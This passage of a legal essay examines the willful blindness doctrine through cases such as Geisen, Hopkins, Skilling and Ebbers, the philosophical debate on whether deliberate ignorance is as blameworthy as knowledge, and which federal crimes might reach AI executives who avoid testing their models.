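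Davis-Besse's managers wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown planned for April 2002, because stopping early would be expensive. To get permission, they told the NRC that their earlier inspections had been thorough. But workers could see the lid only by pushing a camera on a pole through holes about five by seven inches, and old acid deposits hid much of the surface. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer), a government filing in the Supreme Court, lists how many nozzles the inspection videos actually showed. The table compares those figures with the plant's claims to the NRC.

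| Inspection | Nozzles the plant said it had viewed | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles clear enough to rule out small deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 figure mattered most because the plant's safety calculation depended on a nearly complete inspection that year. If almost every nozzle had been sound that spring, no crack could have started before May 1996. The plant's engineers calculated that a crack would need at least seven and a half years to become dangerous, and that the reactor could therefore run safely into 2003.

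The NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found five cracked nozzles. During the repairs, one nozzle tipped over, exposing a football-sized cavity in the lid. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless lining less than half an inch thick.

### What Geisen did not ask

Prosecutors charged Geisen with concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements to it. He admitted at trial that the statements were false but said he had not known that. In *United States v. David Geisen* (2010), Judge Gibbons reviewed the evidence for the Sixth Circuit.

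Much of the evidence suggested that he must have doubted the inspections. In 2000 he had reviewed a report on heavy deposits and lifted a hold on restarting the reactor, writing that workers would clean the lid first, which they never fully did. In June 2001 he approved a memo acknowledging that leaked boron had prevented a detailed inspection the year before. Prasoon Goyal, an engineer, had also sent him many emails about the need to clean the lid and the plant's similarity to the one in South Carolina.

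The evidence of avoidance concerned how he prepared his assurances to the NRC. For a meeting on October 11, 2001, he compiled a slide stating that video recordings had "verified" all the nozzles to be free of the telltale deposits. He said the information came from a colleague, Andrew Siemaszko, but he knew that Siemaszko had not finished reviewing the tapes. He did not recall ever discussing the 1996 figure with Siemaszko face to face. He also wrote captions for photographs of the lid without consulting anyone who had inspected it and, by his own testimony, without first watching the tapes. One caption described a pile of acid as "verified to not be active or wet".

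Investigators said Geisen had told them he watched at least some of the tapes in 2001. If the jurors believed the investigators, he probably knew that the inspections were incomplete, and if they believed Geisen, he had vouched for recordings he had not seen.

After three days of deliberation, the jurors acquitted Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the plant's response, but they had agreed on only some of the counts against Geisen. The judge urged them to keep trying, and they convicted Geisen on three of the five counts. He received three years of probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service, and could not work in the nuclear industry during his probation. Before the indictment, he had turned down an agreement that would have spared him prosecution if he admitted knowingly causing the false statements.

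Geisen argued on appeal that the government had convicted him for what he should have known, which is negligence. The trial judge had called it "a close case". Gibbons held that jurors could infer that Geisen "deliberately chose not to inform himself". The trial judge had given the jurors a stricter test than that phrase, which taken alone would also cover a lazy manager who suspects nothing. He told them that they must find Geisen was aware of a high probability that the statements were false, and that carelessness was not enough. Gibbons also held that the evidence of actual knowledge was sufficient, so any error in giving the instruction would have been harmless.

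Geisen's conviction is more persuasive as punishment for giving assurances than for failing to investigate. He told a regulator that somebody had verified a fact, though he had reason to doubt it and had not checked. Katyal and colleagues made much the same point to the Supreme Court, saying he had not been convicted merely for failing to absorb the plant's history. Geisen wanted the Court to limit the instruction to defendants who took affirmative steps to stay ignorant in order to escape conviction. The government replied that someone who stays ignorant to get a decision he wants from a regulator is no less guilty.

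*Geisen* was decided ten months before *Global-Tech*. A lawyer defending a similar manager today could argue that speaking without checking is not a "deliberate action" to avoid learning something. That argument would probably be stronger in the Seventh Circuit than in the Ninth, where a failure to investigate can be enough.

### "I know nothing, I hear nothing"

Robert Hopkins was vice president for manufacturing at Spirol, a Connecticut company that made metal fasteners and discharged wastewater containing zinc into the Five Mile River. In 1987 he signed an agreement with the state under which the company paid a $30,000 fine for earlier discharges. A stricter permit in 1989 required Spirol to send a sample to an independent laboratory every week. The permit limited zinc to 2 milligrams per liter in any sample and to an average of 1 milligram per liter over a month.

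In *United States of America v. Robert H. Hopkins*, Kearse (1995) described how two employees, Dennis Morrison and Aaron Anderson, tested each sample at the plant before sending it out. If Tuesday's sample had too much zinc, Hopkins had them throw it away and collect another on Wednesday. If that one failed too, he usually told them to dilute it with tap water or run it through a coffee filter. Some of the samples that reached the laboratory contained more tap water than wastewater. Hopkins signed the monthly reports to the state, certifying that they were accurate to the best of his knowledge.

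Morrison testified that on 25 to 30 occasions he told Hopkins he had finally obtained a good sample by diluting or filtering it. Hopkins answered, "I know nothing, I hear nothing." The defense argued that Hopkins had not known about the tampering. The jury convicted him on all three counts, and the judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison.

The jurors had heard one of the narrower versions of the ostrich instruction on the tampering charge. To find willful blindness, they had to conclude that Hopkins avoided confirming the tampering "so that he could deny knowledge if apprehended", and they could not convict him on that theory if he actually believed there was no tampering. His remark to Morrison fits this wording unusually well because it sounds like preparation for a later denial.

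But *Hopkins* is a weak example of a person who lacked knowledge. The same witnesses testified that he had ordered the tampering, and Hopkins made the remark while Morrison was telling him about it. Kearse upheld the instruction because prosecutors may argue willful blindness as an alternative to actual knowledge, but called the evidence of Hopkins's knowledge overwhelming. If the jurors believed Morrison, Hopkins had received the information and then pretended he hadn't.

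### Enron, WorldCom and Hollinger

Prosecutors also used the doctrine in the large financial fraud trials of the 2000s. At the trial of Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the energy company Enron, and Kenneth Lay, its founder, the judge told jurors they could find that a defendant knew something if he had "deliberately closed his eyes" to what would otherwise have been obvious.

Skilling objected that the deliberate ignorance instruction had nothing to do with his defense, which was that he knew what went on at Enron and that none of it was fraud. The Fifth Circuit's *USA v. Jeffrey Skilling* (2009) held that any mistake was harmless, because a jury could hardly convict him for failing to learn about events he admitted knowing about. The trial judge had sentenced him to 292 months in prison, but the Fifth Circuit ordered a new sentencing because of an error in applying the sentencing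 guidelines. The convictions survived again after the Supreme Court narrowed one of the fraud theories used against him, as JURIST's *Federal appeals court denies new trial for ex-Enron CEO* (2011) reported.

Bernard Ebbers, chief executive of the telephone company WorldCom, testified that he had never believed any of the company's public filings to be false. He also said that he signed documents, including annual reports, without reading them in full, and threw a management budget report into the trash unread. The Second Circuit held in *United States v. Ebbers* (2006) that this testimony justified instructing the jury on willful blindness, since Ebbers had also attended meetings about the costs that WorldCom was misreporting. The court upheld his 25-year sentence.

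The two appeals show that the doctrine's importance depends heavily on the defense an executive chooses. It is largely irrelevant if he says he knew the facts but thought they were lawful. If he denies knowing them, he must explain how he avoided finding out, and his explanation may be the evidence that he avoided knowing, as it was for Yi and Geisen.

At Hollinger International, a newspaper company, the ostrich instruction mattered most for the general counsel, Mark Kipnis. He prepared an agreement for a subsidiary to pay chief executive Conrad Black and other executives $5.5 million for promising not to compete with it. The subsidiary's only remaining newspaper was a weekly in a California town of about 7,000 people. Posner (2008), in *United States of America v. Conrad M. Black*, called the idea that Black would start a rival paper there "ridiculous". He held that jurors could infer that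 Kipnis suspected a fraud but "asked no questions lest his suspicion rise to a certainty". Posner called this psychological avoidance, an idea he treated more skeptically in *Macias* seven years later. In 2010 the Supreme Court vacated the judgment because of a separate instruction about fraud, so the case is better evidence of how the Seventh Circuit viewed the ostrich instruction than of what finally happened to the defendants.

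### What the convictions share

In the three hazard cases, a warning had reached the defendant personally. The prosecution of Geisen had a memo he had approved and emails addressed to him. Without that evidence, his complaint that the government was treating everything his company knew as something he knew would have been a good objection. Yi had voiced his own suspicion on the walk-through, and Hopkins received the results of the tests at the plant. A warning that everyone on the factory floor had heard would not prove what an executive believed if it stopped two levels below the executive.

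Each of them also had an easy way to check. Yi only had to open a binder. Geisen could have watched the tapes or telephoned Goyal, who had directed the 1996 inspection. Hopkins could have asked the man standing in front of him how the zinc had disappeared. Removing asbestos or shutting down a reactor was expensive, but finding out whether either was necessary would have cost almost nothing. This weakens the excuse that checking would have cost too much, which is otherwise one of the better explanations a business can give.

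The defendants also personally controlled the decision. Yi's lawyer agreed at sentencing that Yi alone had chosen to scrape the ceilings. Geisen wrote the captions, and Hopkins decided which samples went to the laboratory. Control helps a prosecutor because it makes failing to ask look odd. Macias could say that a man paid to move cash doesn't need to know where it comes from, but a manager who assures a regulator that a reactor is safe can't sensibly say that he didn't need to know its condition. Kipnis had less control, since he was carrying out Black's orders, though he prepared and signed the agreement.

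Yi, Geisen and Ebbers all argued in some form that they had relied on subordinates. Relying on staff is normal in any large company and can be a good defense, because someone who sincerely trusts a competent colleague's report does not think it very likely to be false. The defense failed in these cases partly because the defendants had reasons to doubt what they said they had relied on. Geisen, for example, could not have relied on a review of the tapes that he knew was unfinished. Jurors could also see that each defendant stood to gain from not asking, since the honest answer would have cost his company money.

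Published appeals probably make the doctrine look more effective than it is. The government cannot appeal an acquittal, so when jurors reject the theory there is usually no opinion explaining why, as with Cook's acquittal. He had helped assemble the same letters to the NRC, but the plant had hired him as an outsider to coordinate its response. Perhaps the jurors thought he had received fewer warnings than Geisen, or had less reason to doubt what the engineers told him.

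Prosecutors still use the willful blindness instruction against people who run or work in health care businesses. The chiropractor Carrie Musselman lost her appeal in August 2026. In *United States v. Hasna Bashir Iwas*, a pharmacist sentenced to 100 months for unlawfully distributing controlled substances also challenged the instruction. Neither defendant was an executive of a large corporation, where more layers of staff usually separate executives from warnings.

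### Information that already existed

The executives in these cases mostly avoided information that others had already produced. A laboratory had tested Yi's ceilings before he bought them, Geisen's colleagues had recorded the inspections, and Ebbers had the budget report in his hand. Prosecutors could therefore show jurors what each man would have learned by looking. When nobody has run a test, jurors must decide what it would probably have found, and then whether the defendant expected that result.

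The Davis-Besse case came closest to a decision not to gather information. In September 2000, Geisen took part in a decision to postpone, for financial reasons, cutting access doors that would have let workers see the whole lid. The following June, he approved the memo that put off the next inspection until 2002. Cutting the doors or inspecting sooner would have revealed much more about the reactor than the old tapes could. Prosecutors used this history to show what Geisen suspected, but they charged him with telling the NRC that the plant had already looked, not with failing to inspect.

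## Is deliberate ignorance as blameworthy as knowledge?

When Judge Browning upheld Charles Jewell's conviction, he wrote that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are "equally culpable". Lawyers and philosophers call this claim the equal culpability thesis. Courts need it, or something like it, because a willfully blind defendant may lack the knowledge that a statute requires. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch calls the thesis the courts' traditional explanation for pretending that such a person knew. Judges often repeat the thesis but seldom argue for it, as Husak and Callender complained in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994).

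### The case for equal blame

Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce made one of the few early attempts to argue that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. They wrote in their textbook that no honest person would deliberately avoid the truth for fear of learning that his plan was illegal. Husak and Callender accepted this, but replied that it shows only that the willfully blind are dishonest. Dishonest people are not all equally to blame, because someone can fall short of an honest person's standard by a little or a lot.

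Yaffe (2018) has a better argument. He holds that knowledge matters to blame because people who knowingly do harm show how little weight they give other people's interests. He uses a formal model to argue that a person who fails to inquire shows exactly the same disregard.

Suppose a courier's fee is worth 100 to him. If he knows that the parcel holds drugs, he will carry it only if the harm to other people counts for less than 100 to him. Suppose another courier, offered the same fee, puts the chance of drugs at 90 percent and would count the harm as 105. He would refuse the job if he knew. If he carries the parcel without looking, his expected payoff is 100 minus 90 percent of 105, or 5.5. If he looks first and carries it only when it has no drugs, his expected payoff is 10 percent of 100, or 10, so he will look. A courier who could look without any loss to himself and doesn't must therefore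 care as little about the harm as one who knowingly carries drugs.

The result is exact only when looking takes no time or trouble. If the time or trouble of opening the parcel outweighed 4.5, this courier would do better to leave it shut, even though he would have refused the job had he known what was inside. The reasoning also assumes that anyone who would change course on hearing bad news wants to hear it, and many people don't.

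### What they would have done

In *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), the legal ethicist David Luban distinguished willfully blind people who would have acted the same way had they known from those who would not. Two managers might each leave a safety report unread and ship the product. The first would have shipped it whatever the report said, and only wants to be able to say that he never saw it. The second dreads bad news, but would have stopped the sale had he known what the report said. The first seems as bad as a manager who read the report and shipped the product anyway. The second is weak and evasive, but he does not seem willing to sell a product he knows to be dangerous.

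Psychologists and economists have studied a mild version of this choice. Participants pick between two options that set their own earnings and a partner's. In one setting they see both people's earnings, and in the other they see only their own but can easily reveal the partner's, usually with a click. A meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues pooled 22 research projects with more than 6,000 participants. About 40 percent of people chose not to find out their partner's earnings. Generous choices fell from 55 percent when everyone had the information to 39 percent when people could avoid it.

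If the whole drop of 16 percentage points came from the 40 percent who stayed ignorant, then roughly two in five of them resemble the second manager and would have chosen generously had they known. This poses a difficulty for Yaffe's argument, since these people passed up easily available information that would have changed what they did. The figures don't show how drug couriers or executives behave, because the sums were small, nobody broke the law, and participants had no particular reason to think the selfish option was very likely to hurt their partner.

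Luban's distinction is hard to apply in court, because jurors would have to decide what a defendant would have done in a situation that never arose. Later events sometimes provide evidence. Pentalpha, the fryer maker in *Global-Tech*, took on new American customers after it learned of the patent lawsuit, which suggests that earlier knowledge would not have stopped it. The distinction is also open to question in principle. A man who carries drugs without suspecting anything is innocent, even if he would have carried them knowingly. If what he would have done cannot make him guilty, it is not obvious why what a man who did suspect would have done should settle how much blame he deserves.

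### Bad motives and good reasons

Husak and Callender define willful ignorance partly by the defendant's actual motive. To them, a willfully ignorant person suspects a fact with good reason, fails to use quick and ordinary means of checking it, and wants to stay ignorant so that he has a defense if the police catch him. Judge Kleinfeld wanted a similar motive requirement in *Heredia*.

Husak and Callender did not require the person to think the fact highly probable. In their example, a foreigner offers two tourists $100 each to carry a suitcase home but won't say what is inside. Both refuse. He then offers them a suitcase each and promises that one is empty, without saying which. Both accept, and customs officers find drugs in one. The tourist carrying it thought the chance of drugs was only about even, yet Husak and Callender thought that anyone who would have convicted him for accepting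 the first offer would also convict him for accepting the second. With three tourists and two empty suitcases, each would think his own suitcase was probably clean. The example shows that a person can avoid the truth at any level of suspicion, but it is less convincing as a reason to treat him as knowing, because suspecting a one-in-three chance of drugs is very different from knowing they are there.

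Even with the motive condition, Husak and Callender declined to endorse equal culpability. They thought some willfully ignorant people are as blameworthy as those who know, some less and perhaps some more, and that nobody had a theory good enough to rank them. They suspected a great many deserve less blame, because only people with small parts in a scheme can realistically stay ignorant. A courier can avoid learning what he carries, but the person who organizes the shipments can hardly avoid knowing. This may be true of the drug trade but is less true of companies, since the person at the top of a large organization may find it easier than anyone else to avoid the details. Charles Yi ran the business whose asbestos reports he said he had not read, and Bernard Ebbers ran WorldCom.

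Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) describes two people who cultivate ignorance and seem right to do so: a criminal defense lawyer who suspects that his client will lie on the witness stand, and a doctor treating pain who suspects that a patient may be exaggerating. A lawyer may not knowingly present false testimony, but he also has to defend people who may be guilty. According to Luban, defense lawyers rarely ask a client whether he did it. They ask what evidence the police have, and cut him off if he seems too eager to confess. They do this to preserve deniability, which is very nearly the motive in Husak and Callender's definition, so that test does not distinguish the lawyer from the courier.

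Hellman proposed asking whether the decision to stay ignorant was itself justified. The lawyer's decision was, because the legal system depends on lawyers defending clients without first judging them. The courier has no comparable reason. This test separates the two cases well, but it offers little guidance on degrees of blame. A person whose reason for not looking falls slightly short of a justification has done something wrong, but he is not necessarily as blameworthy as someone who knew.

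### Sarch's repair

In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), Sarch rejects the thesis in its broadest form, along with the restricted versions that he finds in Husak, Luban and Hellman. His own version rests on a duty of reasonable investigation, and its steps are roughly these:

1. A person who suspects a fact and acts anyway is consciously taking a risk, so he already carries the blame that goes with recklessness.
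2. People also have a duty to inform themselves reasonably before doing something that may be harmful. Someone who deliberately stays ignorant may breach it, and the breach adds to his blame.
3. The addition is in proportion to the breach. It is small if checking was difficult or he had a fairly good reason not to, and large if he could easily have checked and the stakes were high.
4. He is as blameworthy as a person who knew only if the addition is at least as large as the gap between recklessness and knowledge.

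The thesis holds when *R* + *D* ≥ *K*, where *R* is the blame for recklessness, *D* the blame for breaching the duty, and *K* the blame for acting with knowledge. Nobody can measure these quantities, but they vary from case to case, so the thesis could hold for one willfully blind person and fail for another. Yi had a binder of test results within reach and sent unprotected workers to scrape the ceilings, so his *D* was large. Carmen Heredia's was close to zero if she really became suspicious only after the last exit.

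On this account, neither rule the judges debated in *Heredia* is quite right. The majority's rule ignores motive, so it can convict people whose breach was slight. Kleinfeld's rule requires that the defendant was preparing a denial, so it would acquit a man who thought it very likely that his factory was poisoning a river and skipped a cheap test purely to save money, even though his breach was serious.

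The account applies most clearly to people whose position gives them a duty to find out. The owner who has 204 units scraped has a much heavier duty to test for asbestos than a tenant who hangs a lamp from a ceiling he thinks probably contains it, so the owner's failure to test is worse. This gives a moral basis to the "heightened obligations to inquire" that the Seventh Circuit found in the cases of the doctor William Mikaitis and the chiropractor Carrie Musselman. It can also explain Hellman's lawyer, whose job does not include investigating his own client's guilt.

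However much his job required him to check, a plant manager who never suspects that the tests are wrong is at most negligent, because this argument applies only to people who were aware of a risk. It is also fair to ask why the law should add the wrong of failing to investigate to the wrong of taking a known risk. If failing to investigate is wrong in its own right, a legislature could make it a separate offense with its own penalty, and courts would not need to treat it as knowledge of something else.

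### Recklessness under another name

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, two American criminal law theorists, argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that blame depends on the risk a person believes he is imposing on others and on his reasons for imposing it. On their view, knowledge is the extreme case of recklessness, in which the person puts the risk at close to 100 percent. Willfully blind people are reckless too, and how blameworthy they are depends on how likely they thought the harm was and why they went ahead.

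Alexander and Ferzan disagree with Sarch about whether refusing to look makes someone more blameworthy. Suppose two couriers are each 90 percent sure that they are carrying drugs. The first has a welded steel box that he can't open, and the second has a paper bag that he chooses not to open. For Sarch, the second may deserve more blame, because he passed up an easy way to avoid doing harm. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, the two seem equally blameworthy, because both took the same risk for the same money. The *Model Penal Code* also treats them alike, though it counts both as knowing that they are carrying drugs.

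In a 1990 article quoted by Husak and Callender, Ira Robbins agreed that "deliberate ignorance constitutes recklessness, rather than knowledge". Husak and Callender accepted only half of this, writing that all willfully ignorant people are reckless but that some reckless people aren't willfully ignorant, largely because they lack the motive that makes ignorance willful.

If these writers are right, a willfully blind person should be acquitted under a statute that requires knowledge, unless the legislature changes it. Robbins suggested that legislatures add recklessness, or a specific provision on deliberate ignorance, to particular crimes. Husak and Callender thought recklessness would catch too many people in drug cases. Firms that import legal goods from drug-producing countries must often realize that a shipment might contain hidden drugs, and under that standard they would have to search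 everything or risk prosecution.

### May judges swap one mental state for another?

Robbins and others argue that even if every willfully blind person is as blameworthy as one who knows, judges may not convict such a person under a statute that says "knowingly". In *The Ostrich Instruction* (1990), Robbins objects that courts take over the legislature's job of defining crimes when they substitute a lesser mental state. He admits that without the doctrine some defendants would escape through a loophole, but he rejects the Code's high-probability formula as a way to close it. Anthony Kennedy made the same complaint about judicial power in both of his dissents.

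Husak and Callender supported the objection with a comparison. Many theorists believe that a man who shoots at someone and misses is as blameworthy as one who hits, since the difference is luck. But nobody concludes that a court may convict the man who missed of murder, because the homicide statute requires a death and equal blame can't replace it. Husak and Callender saw no reason to treat a missing mental state differently.

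One reply is that a person who believes a fact highly probable already knows it in the ordinary sense. Husak and Callender agreed that this is true of some defendants. A courier who overheard the dealers talking may have enough evidence to know what is in the suitcase, and opening it would only confirm what he knows. But they denied that avoidance can turn a belief into knowledge. Suppose Smith and Jones each find a gem and think, on the same evidence, that it is a diamond. Smith has no way to test his. Jones has a ruby and knows that only a diamond will scratch it, but he doesn't try because he would rather not find out. If Smith doesn't know that his gem is a diamond, neither does Jones, because refusing the test gives Jones no extra evidence.

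Defenders of the doctrine can also point out that criminal law makes other substitutions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a man too drunk to notice a risk counts as reckless if he would have noticed it sober. When someone aims at one person and kills another, the law treats him as having intended to kill the one he hit. Neither example settles the matter. The Code's drafters wrote the drunkenness rule for legislatures to adopt, whereas judges developed willful blindness themselves. Husak and Callender suggested that murder may require only an intention to kill some human being, in which case the law substitutes nothing in the second example.

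Congress can write the doctrine into a statute when it wants to, as it did in a 1988 drug law. That law let the owner of a vehicle used in a drug crime avoid forfeiting it if the crime took place without the owner's "knowledge, consent, or willful blindness". Listing the terms separately suggests that Congress did not think "knowledge" covered willful blindness, at least in that law.

Husak and Callender conceded that willfully blind defendants cannot complain of unfair surprise, since they stay ignorant because they know about the crime. But they worried that courts would stretch "knowingly" under political pressure. Most of the convictions they knew of were for drug offenses, and Browning had supported his reading in *Jewell* by citing Congress's wish to deal with the "growing menace of drug abuse". They asked whether courts would read the word more narrowly once drug abuse stopped growing.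 Later prosecutions of executives and doctors make the doctrine look less like a special rule for drug cases, but they do not resolve the objection about who should make such a rule.

The objection is somewhat weaker since *Global-Tech*, which requires that the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed, so what the jury finds is now fairly close to what the statute requires.

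### Whether jurors can tell the difference

All these arguments assume that jurors can separate knowledge from lesser states of mind. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 150 short scenarios in which someone causes harm. Each scenario stated what the person was thinking, for example that he "was aware of a substantial risk" of causing a death. Participants distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct well, but they did not reliably separate knowing conduct from reckless conduct, even with the Code's definitions in front of them. They also did not consistently punish the two differently.

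Those scenarios concerned future results, whereas willful blindness is usually about existing facts. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding Guilty Minds*, therefore wrote new ones about nine crimes, including drug trafficking, receiving stolen goods and selling alcohol to a minor. This time participants had to infer what the defendant, always called John, was thinking. In one version of the drug story, John's uncle, who associates with drug dealers, pays him $100 to take a duffel bag across the Mexican border. John's sister doubts that it's a birthday present, and the uncle winks and says "it's just coffee". The researchers thought recklessness best described John's state of mind in that version. Participants chose from the Code's definitions as follows.

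| What the scenario suggested | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John clearly knew | 81% | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| John was aware of a risk | 28% | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| John should have noticed a risk | 8% | 28% | 53% | 11% |
| John took precautions | 3% | 4% | 20% | 74% |

Participants did well on the scenarios at both ends and divided on those in the middle, where most willful blindness cases fall. Some of that division is reasonable, because the evidence in the middle scenarios was meant to be ambiguous. But from the same wink and duffel bag, more than a quarter of participants concluded that John was knowingly smuggling, while a slightly larger share concluded that he was merely careless.

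In a second experiment, Ginther and colleagues asked participants whether John was guilty under a statute that did not mention any mental state. For seven of the nine crimes, about four in five participants convicted him when he was aware of a risk. About two in three convicted him when the evidence was only weakly suspicious. Ordinary people seem to think recklessness is enough to convict, even for crimes where legislatures usually require knowledge.

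The choices available to jurors also matter. In five studies from 2017, reported in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, mock jurors were less likely to say that a person who harmed someone acted "knowingly" when they could say "recklessly" instead. In a trial for a crime that requires knowledge, jurors may have no lesser charge to choose, which could make them more likely to find knowledge.

### How people judge the willfully ignorant

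Only a few experiments have tested willful ignorance directly, and most participants did not consider it fully as blameworthy as knowledge. Kirfel and Hannikainen (2023), in *Why blame the ostrich?*, ran two studies based on *Jewell*, in which a man transports a suitcase that he has deliberately not inspected. Participants considered him more culpable than an unsuspecting courier but less culpable than one who knew. Their judgments depended on whether he suspected that he was involved in a crime, not on whether the suspicion was reasonable or even true. They were therefore harsher than Husak and Callender, who required good grounds for the suspicion.

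*Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* (Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues, 2023) examined how people judge chief executives instead of couriers. In the first of three experiments, 201 people read about executives who launched products that harmed the environment. In one story, the executive learns from a report that a new study of a fertilizer's key ingredient exists, but not what it found, and decides not to look. Participants rated each executive's responsibility for the harm from 0 to 10. The paper's statistical estimates imply average ratings of about 6.2 for an executive who was ignorant by accident, 7.9 for one who chose not to look, and 9.4 for one who knew.

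Participants also assumed that the executive who didn't look had thought harm more likely. The researchers therefore told 395 new participants how likely the ignorant executives thought harm was, either 20 or 50 percent. The executive who had avoided the study still got more blame than the one who was ignorant by accident, though the gap shrank. Participants also thought that the executive who had avoided the study was more likely to have launched the product anyway, the inference central to Yaffe's argument.

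A third experiment, with 194 people, tested Luban's distinction by telling participants what the executive would have done. Executives who would have launched regardless received blame ratings about 1.2 points higher than those who would have stopped. Choosing not to look still added some blame, but much less when the executive would have launched anyway.

These results fit Sarch's view better than the unrestricted thesis, because people think deliberate ignorance adds to blame, but usually less than knowledge does. The results are weaker evidence about the legal doctrine. The executives in the later experiments thought harm was no more than 50 percent likely, so many would not meet the high-probability requirement. Participants also rated responsibility rather than deciding whether to convict. Popular opinion cannot settle a moral question, but it matters to a doctrine that jurors apply.

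Simons (2022), who worked on the 2018 mock-juror experiments, thinks the doctrine is justifiable in principle. But in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* he recommends that courts narrow it considerably or, better, suspend it until research shows that people can apply it accurately, consistently and fairly. Suspending it would not remove the problem, because jurors would still have to decide whether a defendant who had suspicions acted "knowingly". Without being given an ostrich instruction, more than a quarter of the participants who read about John and similar defendants said the defendant did.

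## Which crimes could turn on what an AI executive knew?

A prosecutor can use willful blindness only if there is a crime to charge. No federal statute makes it a crime to release an AI model without testing it, so a case against an executive would have to rest on an older, more general crime. The most likely are false statements, fraud, computer intrusion, and helping people with weapons or terrorism. These crimes differ in their mental elements and in which fact the defendant must know.

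### False statements and fraud

Section 1001 of Title 18 punishes anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The speaker must know that the statement is false. Prosecutors used the law against David Geisen, who had assured a regulator that the inspections of his reactor were thorough. Suppose an AI executive told a federal agency that a model could not help a novice make a pathogen, when he thought it very probably could and had deliberately avoided finding out. Jurors might find that he knew the statement was false. He would also have to have acted "willfully". Since 2014, the Justice Department has accepted that this means knowing that the conduct is unlawful.

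The same executive does not violate Section 1001 if he truthfully tells the agency that nobody has run the test. Saying nothing usually doesn't violate it either. The statute covers concealment, but courts generally require that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact he concealed.

The wire fraud statute applies to a person who devises a "scheme or artifice to defraud" and sends something by wire, such as an email, to carry it out. The statute does not contain the word "knowingly", but courts require an intent to defraud, and prosecutors often prove it by showing that the defendant knew his statements were false. An ostrich instruction can help them prove that knowledge, as in Carrie Musselman's case, but the jurors must still find that the defendant meant to deceive. The scheme must also aim to obtain money or property. A false claim about a model's safety could qualify if it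 persuaded a customer to pay for the model, but probably not if it only reassured the public.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes it a crime to commit securities fraud "willfully" and, in a separate clause, to "willfully and knowingly" make a false statement in a document the Act requires. A public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify its periodic reports, and they commit a crime if they certify one knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements.

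Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, complains that AI executives can be held personally responsible for misstating revenue to investors but not for their decisions about safety. Tsetis, who invests in Anthropic and xAI, is largely right about those decisions. But the fraud laws also cover a false statement to investors about a model's dangers, if a reasonable investor would have thought the statement important.

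### Computer intrusion

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal hacking law. Its broadest provision applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. Another applies to a person who knowingly transmits a program or command and "intentionally causes damage" to a computer. Justice Department policy, quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), requires prosecutors in these cases to have evidence that, when the defendant entered the computer, he was aware of what made his entry unauthorized.

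Willful blindness could help prove that awareness. Someone who strongly suspects that a password is stolen, and deliberately avoids asking, may count as knowing it. But the access itself must be intentional, and an executive whose company's software breaks into a computer may not have intended any access.

California's computer-access law, section 502 of the state's Penal Code, may be a better fit. It covers a person who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. An executive can cause access without personally using the computer, and the law requires knowledge. Willful blindness could therefore matter more under this law, if California's courts applied the doctrine to it as federal courts would.

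### Weapons and terrorism

The federal ban on biological weapons applies to anyone who "knowingly" develops, produces, transfers or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or who knowingly assists a foreign state or an organization to do so. Because a language model is not a biological agent, its developer could violate the ban only by assisting someone, and the assistance clause does not mention individuals acting alone.

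Section 842(p) of Title 18 covers conduct closer to what a chatbot does. It prohibits teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to further a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits teaching a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use the lesson for such a crime.

Two other statutes punish material support for terrorism, which includes training and expert advice. Section 2339A covers support given "knowing or intending" that it will be used for one of a list of crimes, including biological and chemical weapons offenses. Section 2339B covers knowingly supporting a foreign terrorist organization. The defendant must know either that the US government has designated the group as one or that the group engages in terrorism. The Supreme Court held in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that this knowledge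 is enough, even for people who want to support only the group's peaceful activities.

Knowledge can be enough under all of these statutes, so willful blindness could help prove a violation of any of them. But a prosecutor usually has to show that the defendant knew something about the recipient. A developer that tests a model may learn that the model can explain how to grow a pathogen, but not that a particular customer plans to release one.

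| Offense | Mental element | What the executive would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to the federal government | "Knowingly and willfully" | The statement is false |
| Wire fraud | Intent to defraud | What he told customers or investors is false |
| Securities fraud | "Willfully" | What he told investors is false |
| Computer intrusion (federal) | "Intentionally" | Facts that make the access unauthorized |
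| Computer intrusion (California) | "Knowingly" | The company's agents are entering a computer without permission |
| Teaching weapon-making | Intent, or knowledge of the learner's intent | A particular learner plans a violent crime |
| Material support for a terrorist crime | "Knowing or intending" | Somebody will use the help for a listed crime |
| Support for a terrorist organization | "Knowingly" | The group is designated or engages in terrorism |

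Under most of these laws, what a model can do matters only indirectly, for example because an executive has made a claim about it. None of the entries in the last column is about a model's capabilities alone.

### Knowing about a crime and wanting it

If a customer uses a model to commit a crime, the company would usually be liable only as an accomplice or a conspirator. As Just Security explains, aiding and abetting requires an act that furthers the crime and a purpose of seeing it succeed. Conspiracy requires an agreement and an intent that somebody carry out the crime. Willful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, so it cannot establish that purpose or intent. A person can know that a customer is a criminal without wanting the crime to happen.

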